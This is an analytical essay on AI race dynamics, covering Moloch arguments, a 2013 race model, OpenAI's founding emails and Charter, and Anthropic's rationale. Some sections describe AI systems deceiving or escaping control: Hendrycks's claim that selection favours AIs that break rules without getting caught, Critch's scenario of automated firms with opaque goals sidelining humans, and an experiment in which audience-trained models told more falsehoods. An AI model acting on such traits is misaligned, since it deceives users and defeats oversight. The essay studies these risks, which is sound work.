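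Alexander considered authoritarian rule as a way out of multipolar traps. A ruler with no domestic rivals could stop the traps inside one country and ban dangerous research there, including research on advanced AI. But other countries would carry on and eventually outcompete that country or destroy it, perhaps by accident. This is the closest he came to describing an AI race. He concluded that the only lasting solution was a "Gardener over the entire universe", a superintelligence that shared human values and could suppress all competition. An intelligence explosion might be fast enough to give one AI that power.

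Alexander said little about the competition to build this gardener, and the 2013 model suggests that such a competition would be dangerous. If the first superintelligence can rule permanently, every group has a strong reason to build it first and to fear a rival's success, which in the model's terms is high enmity. The hope that a superintelligence will end all races could therefore make the race to build it worse.

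Nick Bostrom discussed that competition in his book *Superintelligence*, which came out the same summer and which Alexander quoted several times. He wrote that a "race dynamic" exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the rival isn't real. The Allies, for example, hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. Bostrom had helped write the 2013 model, and he summarized it in words in the book, including its ratchet effect. The book was a best seller and introduced the model to many people who would never have read the technical report.

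Bostrom wanted projects to collaborate, preferably from early on, and jointly commit to developing superintelligence for everyone's benefit. Like the 2013 model, this assumes that the teams can improve matters by trusting one another more. Alexander gave the competitors' attitudes much less weight. He imagined factory owners who would like to pay their workers better but can't, because a rival would undercut them and drive them out of business. On this view, the structure of the competition is at fault, and replacing the owners with kinder people would change nothing. Trust is not enough either, since somebody must be able to enforce the rules on everyone. A government can do that within a country, but Alexander thought only a friendly superintelligence could do it for the world.

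### Are the traps as bad as Alexander feared?

José Luis Ricón answered the essay point by point in "Slaying Alexander's Moloch", a post written around the end of 2015 for his blog, Nintil. He argued that people escape most traps because they care about one another at least a little, deal with the same people repeatedly and can make binding agreements. He also doubted that factory owners are trapped. If they don't care much about their workers, bad conditions reflect what the owners want. Brandeis's account of corporate charters raised the same question of motive.

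Ricón proposed a contract for the fish farms that takes effect only if all 1,000 owners sign it. An owner who refuses earns nothing, because the lake stays polluted, while one who signs can expect $700. Once everyone has signed, a court fines anyone who switches off a filter. One owner might still hold out for a payment from the others, and Ricón left it to the courts to decide whether anybody had a right to pollute. This could work for AI companies under a single legal system. It would be much harder between states, because no court above them can make them pay.

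Ricón granted that education and parts of science are closer to what Alexander described. His reply is much less reassuring about AI than about sweatshops, because he had no solution for competing digital minds or a badly designed superintelligence and argued only that people were fairly safe from traps until those arrived.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), objected that Alexander's reasoning depends on perfect competition. Economists use this term for a market with many sellers of identical products, free entry and perfect information, where prices fall to the cost of production. A seller in such a market who cares about anything besides keeping costs down can't stay in business. Mowshowitz accepted in a follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, that such competition would destroy every other value. But plenty of value remains, he argued, so real competition must be imperfect.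 For example, coffee is not regularly poisoned, and most communities get most of their members to contribute.

AI development is also far from perfect competition, since few companies can afford to build the most capable models. That may leave them some money and time for safety. However, two teams are enough for a dangerous race in the 2013 model, because the prize for finishing first drives them. Mowshowitz himself wrote that his optimism "won't cut it against an AGI".

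A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, where the 2013 model originated, raised another doubt in a post called *Moloch*. Technology spreads information as well as temptations, and news that a brand of coffee makes people sick is easy to publicize. Growers who use the pesticide might then lose more than they gained. Such publicity protects customers against harms that people can detect and trace, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. It offers less protection against a small risk of catastrophe, because customers can't observe that risk before the catastrophe happens.

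Replying on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson mainly attacked the remedy. He thought a single global power would be more dangerous than competition. It might decay or destroy itself with no rival to take over, and it might stop people from settling distant places that it could not control. He also pointed out that life has competed for four billion years without losing everything of value. What living things want has changed over that time, and he was content for his descendants' values to change too. He recommended testing solutions to social problems on a small scale and copying the ones that work, instead of creating an all-powerful AI.

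Some readers answered that Alexander opposed only situations in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off, not competition itself. Hanson responded that if Alexander meant only that bad equilibria are bad, this did not support building an AI to rule the world.

His warning about a single power is hard to dismiss, and Shulman and Armstrong had already worried that a monopoly on advanced AI could lead to permanent totalitarianism. The argument from evolution is less convincing for an AI race. Many species have died out without ending life on Earth, but one sufficiently bad AI accident could affect everybody. Small trials are also better suited to a problem like incompatible hospital records, one of Alexander's complaints, than to an AI that nobody can switch off.

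### Companies that automate themselves

In most versions of the race framing, the competitors are the people building AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch focused more on the companies that use AI. He imagined software that can manage a business. In his scenario, companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated ones come to trade mainly with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow. They also supply people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

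Critch told the story in several ways. In one, the software replaces managers before engineers, and in another, engineers before managers. In a third, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries must do the same or lose influence, much as American states did with corporate charters. All the versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it continues if one participant drops out and does not depend on who carries out each step. He counted the safety race in the 2013 model as another example. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, said that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or regulation, explains such failures better than the decisions of particular firms.

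Critch noted that his story had reminded colleagues of Moloch. He wrote that Alexander's essay "does not directly mention AI", but its ending does. He wanted AI systems and companies to have strong preferences against sidelining people, and institutions that would reduce the pressure to compete. He thought both remedies were probably necessary, but did not propose a single world power. He left open how much competitive pressure would be tolerable.

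One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as efficiently as any other, so competition would give it no reason to sacrifice them. Critch's story therefore requires either that concern for people puts a company at a disadvantage or that nobody knows how to build AI that has this concern. He relied partly on the second condition. The companies in his story have goals hidden in opaque software, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

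### Selection among AI systems

Alexander's rats lost their art through selection, without planning. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will change in the same way. He began with three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since they differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and people adopt some more widely than others.

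Selection then favors whatever helps a system spread, including traits nobody wanted. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options and will generally do better. Hendrycks concluded that it is not enough for some developers to build AIs that care about people, because less scrupulous AIs will outcompete them. He thought global coordination could prevent this, but only on an unprecedented scale. Ricón had objected to similar comparisons on the grounds that people, unlike evolution, can foresee a danger and change course.

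Hendrycks cited the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. Performance improved at each step, but people understood the systems less. However, researchers with no rivals might have made the same choices, because the newer methods could do things that the older ones couldn't. The history therefore does not show that competition was the reason AI became harder to understand.

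The argument also depends on a very broad definition of selfishness. For Hendrycks, an AI behaves selfishly if it spreads at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker unemployed can therefore be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument, also applies the term to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. The market plausibly favors selfish AIs in this sense, since companies buy machines that save labor. Whether it favors AIs that deceive people and seek power is a separate and much more important question.

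### An experiment on winning audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested whether training language models to win customers, votes or attention makes them less honest. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different biographies, all played by another language model, chose between them.

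El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the ones most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new items per task and used another AI model to check the messages for falsehoods and other harmful content.

The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the original.

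| Task | Model | Gain in points | Messages with falsehoods, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric also increased in the campaign statements, as did encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts.

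Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou reported in their abstract that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Their headline figures for sales and elections pair gains and harms from different models or training methods, so the table is a better guide.

They repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%, and populism in elections by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The sales gains also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

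This is good evidence for Alexander's point about the pesticide, that what attracts customers can differ from what serves them. It does not test competition between AI companies, because both versions of each message came from the same model and no developer had to decide whether to drop a safeguard in response to a rival. The simulated audience also had no way to check facts, and El and Zou acknowledged that real users might punish a model for making things up.

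When the researchers tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because the company had kept a safeguard against training on election content. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

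## OpenAI's founding case: a well-meaning entrant, 2015–2018

In December 2015, a group that shared many of Bostrom's worries about AI founded OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. The other founders included Greg Brockman, an engineer, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who had left Google. They meant to compete with DeepMind, a London company led by Demis Hassabis that Google had bought in 2014.

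The founders' reasoning is well documented because they later fell out. Musk left the board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages that the lawsuit and OpenAI had made public by the end of 2024, and the trial in spring 2026 added more. A jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The published messages are only a selection, since both sides released them to win an argument and the founders sometimes moved sensitive subjects to the phone.

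Even so, they suggest that the founders' main fear was that a single rival would win and control AGI. The founders worried less that competition would make developers careless, and worries about racing itself come up mainly in 2018.

### Someone other than Google

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would support all regulation and hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

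A month later Altman proposed that the project build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest kind of future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He also proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the technology when the right course wasn't obvious, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

This case depends mostly on its first premise, because one more developer would be much harder to justify if governments could slow AI down. Altman did not argue for the premise in the email. He had some interest in regulation, and he and Musk were planning a public letter about it, but he wanted to start the laboratory before releasing the letter.

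He also didn't explain why it would be bad for Google to win. Musk had stronger views on the question. In November 2015 he proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The following February he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

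At the trial, Musk traced OpenAI's origins to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favors his own species (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing a competitor of his own AI company, so his account should be treated with some caution, but the emails show that he feared Google's AI work well before the lawsuit.

The emails don't show that he was right about DeepMind. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had reported to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish" in a statement in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said the researchers were simply scientists trying to do good with what they found. De Freitas had an interest in defending his old employer, but the founders offered little evidence in these messages of what DeepMind intended to do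 with AGI. In the terms of the 2013 model, the founders' enmity toward DeepMind was high, and it didn't depend on knowing the company's plans.

### Many AIs instead of one

The founders argued publicly for spreading AI's power widely. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that some people favored many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted AI to be available to everyone, instead of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He added that anything OpenAI developed would be open for anyone to use.

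Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated that question quite a bit. Altman answered that society keeps bad people in check because most people are good and can act together, and that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said that if there were only one very powerful AI and it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, nothing could counteract it. Brockman put the same idea to *Wired*'s fact checker in March 2016, adding that the AIs would need "about the same capabilities".

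OpenAI's founders wanted to keep enough competitors that none could dominate. This was nearly the opposite of Alexander's proposal in *Meditations on Moloch* that one benevolent superintelligence end all competition. The founders were closer to Hanson, who considered a single global power more dangerous than rivalry.

Even with equal capabilities, the argument holds only if people can control their AIs and stopping an attack is not much harder than launching one. If one careless owner can cause a catastrophe that many careful owners can't undo, spreading the technology widely makes the catastrophe more likely.

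### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander made this objection six days after OpenAI's announcement, in *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. He began with a parable set in 1920, in which some wealthy people worry that the first country to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. To prevent this, they design a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford. Unless the builder gets everything exactly right, the bomb destroys half the planet. They mail the instructions to every household, with predictably disastrous results.

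He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain, because anyone being able to control the first superintelligence would be better than he could reasonably expect. He instead described a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and kill everyone, so he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and only wants to finish first.

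Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him a lead long enough to cover the delay. Publishing everything destroys that lead. Once Dr. Good works out the principles of AI, Dr. Amoral can download the results and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everybody.

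This was an early use of the race framing against a named organization. In this argument it matters a great deal who is ahead, because a careful leader can use the lead to work on safety, whereas in Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, published the previous year, replacing the competitors with kinder people would have changed nothing. The lead also matters in the public-information case of the 2013 model, where the leader's safety depends on the gap between the two strongest teams, and sharing all results would shrink that gap toward zero.

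Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily correct it. He feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from animal-level to superhuman intelligence within weeks or months. Evolution took tens of millions of years to get from cows to early humans with spears, he pointed out, but humans took only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. An AI might cross the same narrow range very quickly once programmers had the basic principles. Nobody would then have time to distribute AIs widely, and people would learn little about the stronger system from testing the weaker one.

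Alexander also asked what harm from a monopoly could justify such a risk. Microsoft's dominance of personal computing had frightened people, but competitors had overtaken it. Governments could break up a company that grew too strong. The United States had briefly been the only nuclear power and had mostly failed to press its advantage. A company could overpower a government only if its AI advanced too fast for the government to react, but that would be a hard takeoff, when openness was most dangerous. He thought even a world ruled by Google would be far better than extinction.

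That dilemma is clever, but it leaves out a middle case. A company could gain power gradually with the government's approval, or the government could be the monopolist. Shulman and Armstrong had worried about that in 2011.

AI has also developed more gradually since 2015 than Alexander feared, through a long series of models from several companies. This favors OpenAI's assumptions so far. But his point about leads doesn't require a sudden jump, because a careful developer loses its time for testing whenever a careless one can copy its work.

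He ended by guessing at the founders' motives. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying and that several teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI might therefore be "an act of desperation", a gamble by Dr. Good to get ahead and leave room for at least some safety research. The emails support only part of this guess. The founders felt far behind, but they wrote much more about who would win than about how little testing the winner would do.

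### The email from Hassabis

On January 2, 2016, someone emailed Musk to say that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the danger to the world. The sender linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counterarguments.

*OpenAI Email Archives* hides the name of this email's writer, but the trial revealed that it was Hassabis. The Verge lists the exchange as Exhibit 516 and names him as the author, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints the email with his name at the top and bottom. The head of the laboratory that OpenAI had been founded to oppose was therefore warning OpenAI's founders that their plan was unsafe. He also had a commercial reason to want them to promote openness less forcefully, since it was helping them attract researchers, but his argument was the same as Alexander's and does not depend on his motives.

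Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues within minutes. Sutskever replied that the essay was about a hard takeoff. If one occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He didn't dispute this argument, and proposed becoming "less open" as AI got closer. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Meanwhile, sharing everything was the right strategy, at least for recruiting. Musk answered "Yup" an hour after Hassabis's email.

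Altman had told Levy only a few weeks earlier that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The gap between the two positions became partly public, because in March Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The founders had never planned to release everything without checks. In October 2015 Altman had suggested a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he wanted bylaws that required the board's consent.

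Sutskever's answer addresses Alexander's objection but weakens the founding case for OpenAI. If OpenAI kept its most important results to itself, it would no longer be giving many people comparable AIs, and the case for it would depend on its founders being better custodians of AI than Google. Someone would also have to recognize the right moment to stop publishing, and by then rivals would have had years of OpenAI's research to build on.

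### Openness as a cause of racing

In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", a 2017 article in *Global Policy*, Bostrom distinguished between the things a developer could be open about. Sharing safety techniques and goals looked beneficial. He was more worried about the long-run effects of sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities, because this could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. A developer might then be unable to win if it adopted any safety measure that delayed its AI or reduced the AI's performance. In the short term, he expected more openness to be mostly good for society.

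The 2013 model suggests how these effects trade off. Armstrong and colleagues recommended sharing discoveries to reduce enmity, but sharing also makes teams more alike in capability, which lowers µ. In the no-information case, if teams are already skimping on safety, and publishing everything halves µ, enmity must also halve to keep safety at the same level.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and apply it with far more computing power. He argued that an organization that kept publishing but couldn't seriously compete might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free.

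Ben Hoffman went further in "OpenAI makes humanity less safe", a 2017 post on LessWrong. He argued that if OpenAI was doing work relevant to superintelligence, its existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely, and publishing its results helped people who cared less about safety. This mechanism is easy to check in the 2013 model, though whether it played out that way is a separate historical question.

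Two teams with µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and no information choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Suppose a third team enters with the same range of possible capabilities but no enmity, meaning it wants a working AI and doesn't mind who builds it. If it takes every precaution, it wins only about 4% of races, and the risk stays at about 50%.

But the newcomer has a reason not to take every precaution. Its rivals' AI fails about half the time, so it can improve the world's chances by being a little less careful and winning more often. Its rivals then become less careful too. In equilibrium, the newcomer has cut its safety to 0.68, its rivals have cut theirs from 0.5 to 0.43, and the total risk has risen to 54%, slightly more than with two teams. If the newcomer had been as hostile as its rivals, the risk would have been 67%, so its good intentions prevent most of the increase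 that a third team would otherwise cause.

This result assumes that the newcomer is no more skilled than its rivals. A much more skilled one could win while taking full precautions, which is roughly what the founders hoped to achieve by hiring the best researchers. The calculation also covers only the risk of disaster, but the founders were trying to prevent a monopoly too.

### Keeping up with Google

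OpenAI faced competitive pressure from its first day. On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined. The founders raised each person's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. The following February, Musk wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and urged his colleagues to create a sense of urgency at OpenAI. He was recommending the kind of exaggerated fear of a rival that Bostrom had warned could start a race.

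By the end of 2016 he doubted that a nonprofit could ever work with enough urgency. In July 2017 Sutskever said that to keep up, OpenAI needed the best AI results every year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware, but $10 billion was far more than the founders had raised. That month Musk and Brockman also cited China's ambitions as a reason to change course.

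Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become a for-profit company, but not on who should run it. OpenAI (2024) stressed this agreement when it published their emails in its own defense. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have control at the start. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and said it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

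Musk broke off the talks within minutes. Altman later told the jury that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said perhaps he should pass it to his children. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports the testimony.

This quarrel is the best evidence that the founders cared about concentrated power in general, not only about Google. Brockman and Sutskever applied the argument to their largest donor even though doing so was against their interests. The quarrel also exposed a weakness in Altman's original proposal, since "someone other than Google" might be no safer than Google.

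Some evidence, most of it from early 2018, points the other way. On January 31, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that it should expand but keep the "moral high ground", partly by working harder on safety than other institutions did. He used the race framing explicitly, writing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the same email, though, he called for a massive data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He wanted OpenAI to compete hard for most of the race and hold back near the end.

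A few weeks later Musk announced his departure to about 50 or 60 employees and described his plans to pursue AGI at Tesla. Joshua Achiam, a 25-year-old who had joined a few months before, objected that Musk seemed to be racing and that this was unsafe and reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Achiam told this story at the trial. *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, added that colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had given Achiam a small golden statue of a donkey's hindquarters to mark the exchange.

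Some people at OpenAI did worry about careless racing, though Musk's reaction suggests that not everyone welcomed the concern equally. The leaders' messages about Google and DeepMind mostly have a different theme. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who advised Musk and was his link to OpenAI, told him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone could "slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could. Neither of them suggested an agreement with DeepMind for both sides to be more careful, the remedy that Bostrom would have recommended and the 2013 model would have supported.

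An undated note among the trial documents shows how easily talk of a race can become a reason to speed up. Its writer mentions "race dynamics" with Hassabis and concludes, "gotta get there first". PC Gamer, in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, credited the note to Altman and guessed that it was written between 2016 and 2018, but neither the author nor the date is certain.

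### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published its Charter on April 9, 2018. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk had replied within the hour that it sounded fine. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, to do safety research and to cooperate with other institutions. It also said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating policy and safety would not be enough. It expected to publish less in the future because of safety and security concerns, much as Sutskever had proposed two years earlier.

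Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might turn into a race that left too little time for safety. It would work out the details in separate agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

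A promise like this could help even if OpenAI never had to keep it. In the public-information case of the 2013 model, the leader skimps on safety because the runner-up might overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.2. If the runner-up is certain to drop out and help, the leader can take every precaution. The clause also gives the runner-up an alternative to gambling on a shortcut, as the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* does when it is slightly behind.

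The promise must be predictable to have this effect, but it leaves most of the important questions open. OpenAI named no outside body to decide whether the trigger had been met, so OpenAI, which had the most to lose, would presumably decide. The two-year estimate would be a matter of opinion, and AGI was hard to define. The draft that Musk saw described it as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically-valuable creative work". The published version dropped the word "creative", which alone could move the trigger by years.

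The clause also applies only to projects that OpenAI considers value-aligned and safety-conscious. DeepMind was the most likely leader in 2018, and the founders had spent three years describing it as a potential dictator. In his January email, Brockman had referred to the "fig leaf" of safety work at other institutions. Unless OpenAI changed its mind about DeepMind, the clause would not have applied to it. The promise also excludes any careless leader, against whom racing might be most dangerous.

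The clause has a further gap when the race is close. OpenAI promised to stop competing if another project was about to build AGI "before we do". Two developers that are nearly level can each believe they are ahead, and neither would then have to yield. In the 2013 model, teams take the fewest precautions when they are nearly level. The clause would also not require a developer in the lead to slow down or share its advantage, whatever its rivals were doing.

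The promise still had some value. It was public and specific enough that employees and outsiders could hold OpenAI to it, and few commercial organizations would offer to abandon their main project to help a competitor.

### What became of the clause

OpenAI restated the promise in March 2019, when it created a company whose investors could earn only a limited return. It explained in the draft announcement Altman sent to Musk that it had not been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit and had feared losing its mission if it became an ordinary business. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial interests.

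The new structure is a partial example of a race to the bottom in Brandeis's sense. The founders had chosen a nonprofit so that they would not have to answer to shareholders. In 2019 they still valued this independence but gave up part of it because they could not otherwise afford to compete. However, the independence was a safeguard against the pursuit of profit, and its partial loss does not show that OpenAI tested its models any less.

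OpenAI also changed the wording of its promise. It now said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization, even if its investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritize safety. Like stopping, merging would reduce the number of competitors. But merging organizations can bargain over who is in charge, while the Charter had offered help without asking for a share of control.

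Some people who worked there came to doubt that OpenAI meant it. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that the Charter had been used as a "smoke screen" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that Altman had lied to employees about agreements that forbade them to criticize the company after leaving, and so was probably insincere about other things. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his argument is about Altman's character in general rather than a specific occasion when OpenAI should have stopped competing and assisted another project but refused.

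Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published on April 26, the day before the trial began, lists five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not include the stop-and-assist clause or use the word "race". The nearest equivalent to the clause is under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

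In some ways this is broader than the clause. It allows for several developers to pause at once, and it includes governments, which can make rules for companies that would otherwise undercut one another. It could also apply when OpenAI is in the lead. But it is an expectation, with no trigger and no commitment to give way to anyone. A company could hold to it and still race until it judged the problems serious enough.

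Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He did not mention the Charter's promise to stop competing, which the new principles lacked, or say whether those principles replaced the Charter. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with that promise intact.

The older fear of concentrated power survived much better. When Altman wrote the 2026 post, OpenAI was one of the few companies that might control superintelligence. He opened it by contrasting a future in which a few companies have that control with one in which people hold decentralized power, and he preferred the second, as he had in 2015.

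## Anthropic's case: compete in order to raise standards

OpenAI's Charter dealt with the end of a race, when one project is about to succeed. A year later, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what would keep companies careful while they were still competing. They considered why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market first, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and the market make a drug company pay for much of the harm its unsafe products do. Together, these pressures keep safety at a level that regulators and customers will accept.

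AI companies face the same pressures, but Askell and colleagues expected them to be weaker. Customers can't judge the safety of a neural network, and its developer may not be able to either. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if the first failure is a catastrophe. Many of the victims would not be customers. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants harms the defendants, not the court that bought it. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst accidents. Regulators lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another, much as American corporations moved to New Jersey.

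Competition weakens these incentives further. A company that was sure to be first would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators rewarded it. Rivals make speed more valuable, and in the worst case the companies cut safety until winning is barely worthwhile. This argument assumes that being first brings an advantage, and Askell and colleagues admitted that it may not. Late entrants can learn from the leader's research, and some studies of other industries have found that they often do better than the first company.

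### How a penalty changes the game

By cooperation, Askell and colleagues did not mean a truce. Companies cooperate if each maintains an acceptable level of safety work, and they can go on competing over everything else. A company will do this if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where p is the chance it gives to its rival being careful. The other letters are its own payoffs: a if both companies are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless and d if neither is careful. Five things therefore make cooperation likelier: more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain from care (a), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher b), a smaller gain from cheating (a lower c) and a worse result when everyone cheats (a lower d).

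In the first example, a was 5, b was −2, c was 6 and d was 2. No value of p satisfies the condition, so both developers went fast. Now suppose that large customers stop buying from any developer that skips certain safety tests, and that this lowers a fast developer's payoff by 3 whatever its rival does.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | −2, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, −2 | −1, −1 |

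A developer now does better by being careful if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of being careful. With a penalty of 2, that chance would have to be more than two in three.

At a penalty of 3, both developers going fast is still an equilibrium, so trust matters. Askell and colleagues argued that companies can build trust by letting others see what they do, but that distrust also leads to more distrust. The penalty may disappear if both developers skip the tests, because customers who need AI would have no careful developer to buy from. If the penalty applies only when the rival is careful, the chance that the rival is careful must again be above two in three for caution to be the better choice. A regulator's fine could still apply when both developers skip the tests. Askell and colleagues noted that the American nuclear industry's self-inspection program has a better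 reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

### Why a safety company would build frontier models

Askell later joined Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Its early public case for competing was mainly that safety research requires frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. It adds that some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself according to written principles. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, showing this will also require evidence from large models, and Anthropic promised to "sound the alarm" in that case.

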